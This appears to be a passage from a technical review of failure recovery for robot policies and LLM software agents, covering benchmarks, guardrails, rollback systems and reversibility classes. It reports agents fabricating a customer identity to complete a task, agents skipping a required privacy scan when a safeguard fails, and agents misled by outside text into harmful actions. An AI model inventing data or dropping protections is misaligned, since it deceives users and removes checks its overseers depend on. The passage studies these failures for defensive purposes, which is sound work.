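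The researchers then added 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery to the training data of two policies. The recovery rate of GR00T N1.5 rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, and its success rate from a clean start rose from 86.5% to 87.2%. OpenVLA-OFT's average recovery rate rose from 23.0% to 25.4% according to the benchmark's results table, though the paper's text gives the starting figure as 20.8%. Its success rate from a clean start fell from 97.1% to 96.6%.

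Liu and colleagues' clean-start results are weak evidence for their conclusion that recovery training transfers poorly to failures that arise during ordinary runs, because such a small improvement in recovery would barely change the clean-start success rate. If GR00T goes wrong in 16.4% of ordinary runs and recovers in 17.8% of those, it succeeds in 86.5% of runs, which matches its reported rate. Raising its recovery rate to 21.2% would add only about 0.6 percentage points, and the measured rise was 0.7. The same calculation for OpenVLA-OFT gives a gain of about 0.1 points, far too small to detect. The training schedules also differed, so the extra data may not be the only cause of any change.

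A clearer result is that policies recovered less often when they executed more actions between camera images. At 20 actions a second, a policy that executes 32 actions at a time goes 1.6 seconds without a new image, compared with 0.2 seconds for one that executes four.

Liu and colleagues also report that world-action models recover more consistently. These policies learn which actions to take and build on models that predict how a scene will change. Consistency is 1 minus the standard deviation of the recovery rates across tasks, so a policy that never recovers gets a perfect score of 1. The two world-action models scored 0.88 and 0.87, higher than the other policies, but their recovery rates were often lower. At the easiest level of LIBERO-Object, they recovered in 10.8% and 9.3% of attempts, compared with 48–56% for the other four policies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that consistency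 has to be read together with the recovery rate.

RoboRecover reports more favourable results for world-action models. LingBot-VA had the best overall recovery rate on RoboTwin, and Fast-WAM came second on LIBERO. The two benchmarks tested different models with different training, so their results don't show whether predicting the scene helps recovery.

### Injected errors and small real-world tests

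A policy that copies complete recovery demonstrations can also learn the mistakes in them, such as dropping a block before picking it up. To address this, RePO-VLA, the training method that accompanies FRBench, first trains the policy on the corrective parts alone. It then trains on complete demonstrations in which each moment has a value, low for mistakes and high for corrections. In operation, the policy always receives the highest value as an input.

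FRBench's main simulated test holds the gripper open for about a second as the robot starts to grasp. Over ten tasks, π0.5 trained only on successful demonstrations succeeded in 15.0% of runs and RePO-VLA in 37.0%. With randomised scenes, the figures were 15.4% and 43.0%.

The paper's summary cites a rise in success rate from 20% to 75% on real robots. This result covers two tasks, pouring water and folding a towel, and required four times the original amount of recovery data. With the original amount, the average success rate over four tasks rose only from 20% to 30%. The two-task result is based on ten trials per task, so successes rose from 4 to 15 out of 20, with 95% intervals of about 6–44% and 51–91%. The improvement on those two tasks is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

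Liufu and colleagues state that their method handles failure families it has already observed, not arbitrary new ones. The FSR-Bench comparison also uses the same kinds of failure for training and testing, though the individual states differ. FSR-Bench counts a run as a success once the robot has restored a workable scene, while RoboRecover requires the robot to finish the task. Recovery rates from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly.

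### What the tests leave out

RoboRecover excludes runs with irreversible damage, and LIBERO-Recover counts a state as a failure state only if the robot can still complete the task. These restrictions make sense for testing whether a policy can recover, but they remove the cases that matter most for safety. Neither benchmark tests whether a policy recognises that its task has become impossible.

The scoring also ignores harm during recovery. A policy that stops beside a leaning bottle scores zero, just like one that knocks the bottle over, and a policy that finishes the task after hitting something else can get a full score. In their survey of robot manipulation, Kim and colleagues warn against treating task success as direct evidence of safety. They find few safety benchmarks for manipulation and describe the existing measures, including those for recovery, as fragmented.

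Another gap is that RoboRecover's screening discards any scenario that the four reference policies almost never solve. Some of these scenarios may be impossible, but others may need a skill that none of the four has learned. A better recovery method could be valuable for solving those, but the benchmark would not measure that.

These benchmarks also test recovery without a safety filter. A dropped block may be new to the task policy but not to a filter trained on recordings of hundreds of dropped blocks. A test of protection against unseen failures therefore needs failures that are new to both. UNISafe's Jenga replays did not ensure this, because UNISafe's training data included 90 failures. RoboRecover keeps its training and test runs separate, but it does not reserve a whole type of deviation for testing.

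### A fair test of an unseen failure

A stricter test would hold out a whole kind of failure, such as every case in which the robot loses its grip. The designer would have to remove it from all of the following:

- the demonstrations and recovery examples that train the task policy
- the recordings that train the world model, and the labels that train the failure classifier
- the data used to calibrate thresholds and tune other settings
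- any list of possible failures given to a monitor or recovery system

Removing only the labels would not be enough, because the world model could still learn from the recordings how dropped objects behave. A vision-language model's pretraining data may also include dropped objects. In that case, the tester can say only that the failure is new to the parts trained for this robot.

The tester should then run the task policy alone, with the filter, and with the filter and recovery method together, using the same starting states each time. These should include ordinary states and some from which the task is impossible. Testing a second version of the system that was also trained on the held-out kind of failure would show how much performance depends on having that failure in the training data.

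An evaluation needs to report failures, incomplete tasks, interventions and refused safe actions together. A filter that halts at every unusual image can have no failures but complete no tasks. A filter that interrupts constantly may prevent as many accidents as one that rarely interrupts, so the number of interventions is needed to tell them apart.

Refused safe actions are harder to count, because the robot never executes them. In a simulator, the tester can save the state at each refusal, execute the refused action in a copy of the simulation and then switch to the safety policy. If the copy avoids failure, the refusal was unnecessary. This method gives a minimum count, because an action that leads to failure in the copy might have been safe with a better safety policy. On a real robot, the tester can only check how often the filter refuses actions from recorded runs that ended safely.

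### How many trials are enough

As calculated earlier, it takes 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Fifty such runs show only that it is below about 6%. Small tests are even less precise when the rate is near 50%. If a robot recovers in 10 of 20 trials, the 95% interval for its true recovery rate is about 27–73%.

When comparing two systems, a tester needs about 200 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in failure rate from 20% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same starting states for both systems can reduce this number, because differences in difficulty then affect both equally.

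Repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one, because attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result. π0.5's result on LIBERO came from five attempts at each of 200 scenarios, and its 95% interval is about 5 percentage points either way. With 1,000 independent trials, the interval would be about 3 points either way.

The same limit applies to kinds of failure. A thousand trials with dropped blocks can give a precise failure rate for dropped blocks, but they test only one kind of failure. Suppose a designer holds out four kinds in turn and the system copes with all of them. Even if the four were a random sample of everything that could go wrong, the system might still fail on about half of all kinds, since a system that copes with only 47% of kinds would pass all four tests about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The four are unlikely to be a random sample, because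 a designer can only hold out failures that someone has already thought of.

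## Filters and recovery for software agents

A software agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a database. It writes a tool call as text, receives the result as text and then writes its next call. The main ideas behind safety filters still apply because the language model is a task policy that takes actions in sequence, as a robot's policy does.

One of them is the unsafe set. Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a cart with items at $40, $35, $20 and $10. It may remove two items before checkout, and only the total at checkout counts. If it removes the two most expensive items, $30 remains, so the safety value is +$20. If it removes the $10 item first, the best next step is to remove the $40 item, which leaves $55, so the safety value is −$5. The agent hasn't checked out yet, but it can no longer stay within the budget.

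Harm can also build up over a conversation in which every reply is acceptable on its own. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue that language models therefore need a separate layer, like the one many robots have, that monitors the whole interaction and can intervene. They tried this in small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. None of these cases centres on tool use, and the researchers don't claim absolute guarantees.

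Software agents differ from robots mainly in how much they can undo. A computer can copy text, files and database records exactly, so restoring a saved copy can recover a deleted file completely. Waiting is also safer for most software agents than for a drone or a car, although they can still miss a deadline. But restoring a saved copy doesn't reverse a payment or an email, because the effects extend beyond the computer.

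### Replacing a risky output instead of refusing it

Many guardrails for language models classify text and refuse to continue if it looks unsafe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing can itself cause harm. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, for example, blocking its output leaves the car on course to crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns a safety value and a safety policy together, so it can replace a risky action with a safer one.

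ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, further trained with reinforcement learning. It encodes a text description of the situation into its own latent state and doesn't need access to the agent's internals, so one copy can protect several different agents. During training, a simulator supplies the true margin to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. ReGuard learns from these margins with the same discounted Bellman equation that robot filters use. When deployed, it replaces the agent's action if the action's safety value is zero or lower.

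When the replacement is free text, ReGuard builds it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It combines an ordinary language model's score for each token with the safety value:

probability ∝ exp((language score + β × safety value) / T)

Here β is the weight on safety, and T controls how random the choice is. Suppose the language scores are 1 for "left" and 2 for "straight", and the safety values are +0.5 and −1. With T = 1 and no safety term, "left" has a 27% probability. Setting β = 2 changes the totals to 2 for "left" and 0 for "straight", which raises the probability of "left" to 88%.

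In the main test, a simulated car had to reach its goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving the road. At each step, the model received a description in words and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. Each policy in this table drove the car the whole way:

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
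| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did almost as well as a policy that had access to the car's exact position. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is less informative, because ReGuard was trained in this simulator and the GPT models were only prompted.

ReGuard was worse at judging when its own safety policy would fail. It approved 99% of the actions after which that policy kept the car safe, but it also approved 44% of the actions after which the policy failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover.

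The researchers also used ReGuard as a filter for three Llama models and compared it with Llama Guard, a classifier they retrained for the driving task. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which a real car can't do. Giving Llama Guard a separate safety policy helped little because it had learned to flag only actions that cause a failure at the next step, when it is often too late to steer away.

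In another test, a language model played a human driver, and ReGuard could only give written advice. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The share of unfinished runs rose from under 1% to about 10%. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard received the correct steering action in advance, so this test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find the safe action.

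The shopping test resembled the earlier example, with a $50 budget and at most five removals. ReGuard kept 7 of 8 carts within budget, compared with 5 for the same small model without the safety training. GPT-4o also kept 7 within budget, without special training. Eight carts are too few to show a reliable difference.

ReGuard's switching rule uses only the safety value, with no uncertainty estimate. Pandya and colleagues note that one latent state can correspond to several real situations, all of which would have to be safe, but for simplicity they assume that each latent state corresponds to only one. An unfamiliar web page could therefore get a high safety value with no sign that the value is unreliable. ReGuard also needs a simulator that reliably reports whether harm occurred, which many software tasks lack.

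### What agents do after a blocked action

A simpler approach is to block the action, give the agent the reason and let it look for an alternative. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for agents handling airline and shop customer service in τ-bench, a set of simulated tasks with explicit rules. For example, an agent must verify a customer's identity before it changes a booking.

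The researchers used two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the version with the most checking, the same model plans each step, proposes an action and verifies it against the rules. If the verifier rejects the action, the agent gets the reason and tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the system executes the last proposal anyway, so the verifier is not a strict filter. Agents reached this limit in only 28 of 1,980 episodes.

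Sah and colleagues report a "safety recovery" rate of 38.9% and a "policy recovery" rate of 23.9% for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, from 41 interventions. They give only one definition of recovery, the share of episodes with at least one intervention that succeed, and don't explain how the two measures differ. An intervention can be either a rejection by the verifier or an error message from the environment. An episode counts as a success if the final database is correct, even if the agent broke a rule on the way. These rates therefore don't show how often an agent found a safe alternative.

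They also look less alarming next to the overall success rate in the same setting, which was only 25.3%. Across episodes with a verifier, the agents succeeded in 21.3% of those with no rejection or error, 18.7% of those with only rejections, 13.1% of those with only environment errors, and 7.7% of those with both. The success rate was therefore only slightly lower in episodes with rejections alone than in those with neither problem.

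A more useful measure is how often an agent completed the task without breaking a rule, which was at most 5.3% of the time in any setting, even though the verifier detected as many as 94% of rule-breaking proposals. The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one episode without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted these details, and the agent got full marks for the task.

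Sah and colleagues suggest using an ordinary program to check whether each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. This check would not depend on a language model's judgement, but they did not test it.

The versions with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as an agent that acts directly, and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. This overhead is the "verifier tax" of the title, although some of it comes from the planning step. Token use grew faster than the number of calls because each call processes a longer history. Both models are small, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones may recover differently.

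### Rolling back files and context

Blocking an action does not repair mistakes the agent has already made. The agent may have overwritten a file several steps earlier, and its context (the instructions, earlier calls and results that the model receives) may contain false conclusions that lead to more mistakes. Rollback restores an earlier version of the files, the context or both.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, present a system that restores both. It works as follows:

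1. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the system saves the context and records any changes to the files in the agent's workspace.
2. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it calls a rewind tool, which lists the saved checkpoints and summarises what happened after each.
3. The agent chooses a checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which idea proved wrong and what to try instead.
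4. The system restores the files and the context, adds this note and any earlier ones, and the agent continues from there.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then produce a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way, because they were used to test whether the library would reject bad input. All three agents in the comparison ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which replaced the damaged files with valid ones.

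The agent without rollback tried to recreate the damaged files but could not reproduce their exact contents, and it passed 9 of the 10 checks. Another agent restarted from the beginning 26 times. Each restart restored the files but discarded the finished repairs, and its last attempt passed 8 checks. The agent with AgentRewind returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs and a note about the bad setting, and passed all 10 checks.

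This task comes from MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks that the same researchers built. With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the number of completed tasks from 51 to 72. The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
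| Without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than no rollback. The agent then continued from a context that did not mention the later changes to its files. Restoring both without a note was also worse than no rollback. One likely reason is that the agent repeated its mistake until five consecutive submissions failed on the same check, which ended the run.

Software states can be copied exactly, so Zhuang and colleagues could also run a test that is very difficult with real robots. They copied the final files and context of 50 failed runs and let an agent continue from each copy with and without AgentRewind. The agent completed 15 of the tasks with AgentRewind and 4 without it. All 50 runs had already failed without rollback, so selecting them probably makes the difference look larger, as it did for robot policies tested on their own failures.

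In MettleBench, the agent can submit its work for checking and receive a description of the first failed check. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on this feedback to identify when a run has stalled, and many real tasks don't offer it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

### Deciding when to go back

An agent that doesn't notice its mistake won't ask for a rollback. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the decision to a reviewer, a separate call to the same language model. Its method, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), saves the environment and the context before each action. Reviews take place on a schedule, and the agent can also request one and give a reason, but it cannot start a rollback or choose the checkpoint.

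If the reviewer decides that the agent should continue, it gives an urgency score ρ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next review:

L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, the next review comes 7 steps later at an urgency of 0.25 and 4 steps later at an urgency of 1.

If the reviewer decides on a rollback, another model call finds the part of the run that probably caused the problem. It then looks for the latest checkpoint in that part from which the agent can avoid the same obstacle, so that the rollback doesn't discard more useful work than necessary.

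RIR then stores the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure in its memory. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which comes only from the restored context, because a rollback can make earlier descriptions of it false. For example, suppose the agent in a text-based game found a key in a drawer, picked it up and then got stuck. After a rollback to the start, the key's location is still useful information, but the agent is no longer holding the key.

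Yu and colleagues tested RIR with three language models on text-based household tasks, text-based science experiments, and general questions that require tools. RIR had the highest average success rate with each model, 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best alternative. It came first in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. The exception was on the general questions, where a method that only writes reflections on its failures scored 52.6% and RIR scored 50.7%.

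In ablations on the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 had a success rate of 67.9% with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with reflection alone and 76.8% with both. With a fixed review schedule, the system carried out more reviews and rollbacks, but its success rate was only 69.0%.

RIR uses ρ, an urgency rating from a language model, to time the next review, but a rating of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of failure. None of ReGuard, AgentRewind and RIR uses a calibrated uncertainty estimate to start a recovery. KnowNo does calibrate a language model's confidence, but when the model is unsure, the robot asks a person to choose between possible next steps rather than undoing an action.

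A designer could calibrate a rollback alarm on the urgency scores of successful runs, as is done for a robot's runtime monitor. The resulting limit on false alarms would hold only if new runs came from the same mix of tasks, which is hard to ensure for an agent that edits code one day and books flights the next.

The harm from a false or missed alarm also depends on the agent's next action. If the system can restore everything exactly, an unnecessary rollback wastes some work and computing time. A missed alarm just before an agent sends money can do far more harm. A sensible threshold would therefore be stricter before irreversible actions, which requires identifying those actions.

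### Actions that cannot be undone

AgentRewind restores only the files in its workspace. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so a rollback can be harmful. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, runs into an error and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. The restored context has no record of the payment, so the agent may pay again unless its note mentions the first payment.

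Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose sorting actions by how well they can be undone before the agent takes them:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Reading a database | Act |
| R1 | Can be restored exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Can be compensated for at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
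| R3 | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort to recover | Closing a browser tab with unsaved text | Ask every time |
| R4 | Cannot be undone | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A payment could fall into R2 if a refund is certain and its cost is known, or into R4 if nobody can get the money back.

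An ordinary program assigns the class from the tool's name and the details of the call. It starts from the tool's most serious possible effect and lowers the class only if a rule matches a specific, safer use. Unknown tools are R4. By default, the program prompts a person before actions in R2 to R4 and leaves the existing permissions in place for R0 and R1. If the system can save the earlier state first, an operator may lower some actions to R1. If the save fails, the original class applies again.

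The classes depend on the judgements used to assign them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving AI suggestions. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Some differences arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether to count people who might be notified of a change.

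The researchers also applied the system to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before any action other than reading, so it did not reduce interruptions. In 29 runs where outside text had misled the agent into a harmful action, the system would have asked before that action every time, and the simple rule in 18. The system would have caught the other 11 only because of an added rule that treats fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data the agent has already read. Because these were recordings, the researchers could not observe how a person would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

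Restoring data exactly can still cause harm if someone else has used it in the meantime. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and a colleague then changed another paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work. A program that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged and let a person decide.

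A database test had a similar result. The agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table restored the database to its original state but destroyed the new row. A rollback system like AgentRewind would face the same risk in a folder that several people or agents share. A test that only compares the restored state with the original would count both cases as perfect recoveries.

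Recovery can also depend on the browser and the type of text field. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. A label based only on the action "close tab" cannot capture these differences, so an operator who relies on an undo has to test it on the actual system.

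### When recovery drops a protection

An agent can also recover from an error by skipping a safety step. Suppose it is instructed to scan a report for private data before uploading it, but the scanner is unavailable. The agent may wait, find another scanner or upload the report unscanned. The report may arrive in all three cases, so a test that checks only whether the task succeeded would not reveal the skipped scan.

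Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, found that agents can drop protections in this way during ordinary replanning. They tested several language models on file changes, uploads and database queries while a protective service was failing. Some agents continued without the protection, and most of those still completed the task. Telling an agent clearly that the check had failed did not reliably stop it from continuing. The protection was also missing in about a third of the runs where nothing had failed, so recovery was not the only cause.

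Argus stores the safety requirements separately from the agent's plan, so changing the plan can't remove them. It checks the requirements immediately before an action takes effect. The agent may use a different tool or sequence of steps, as long as it provides the same protection. For example, if the agent must keep a copy of a file before editing it, any copying tool will do, but a copy made after the edit doesn't count. Similarly, a scan of a file no longer counts if the file changes afterwards.

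When Argus blocks an action, it can report the missing requirement to the agent and guide it to a permitted alternative. In the researchers' tests, protection did not drop while the checks were active. Blocking alone left some legitimate tasks unfinished. The guidance helped some models complete more of these tasks but made little difference for others.

This is stronger than the verifier in Sah and colleagues' study, which executed the last proposal after three rejections. It works only if every sensitive action passes through the check and the written requirements are correct. If no permitted way to finish the task remains, the agent has to stop.
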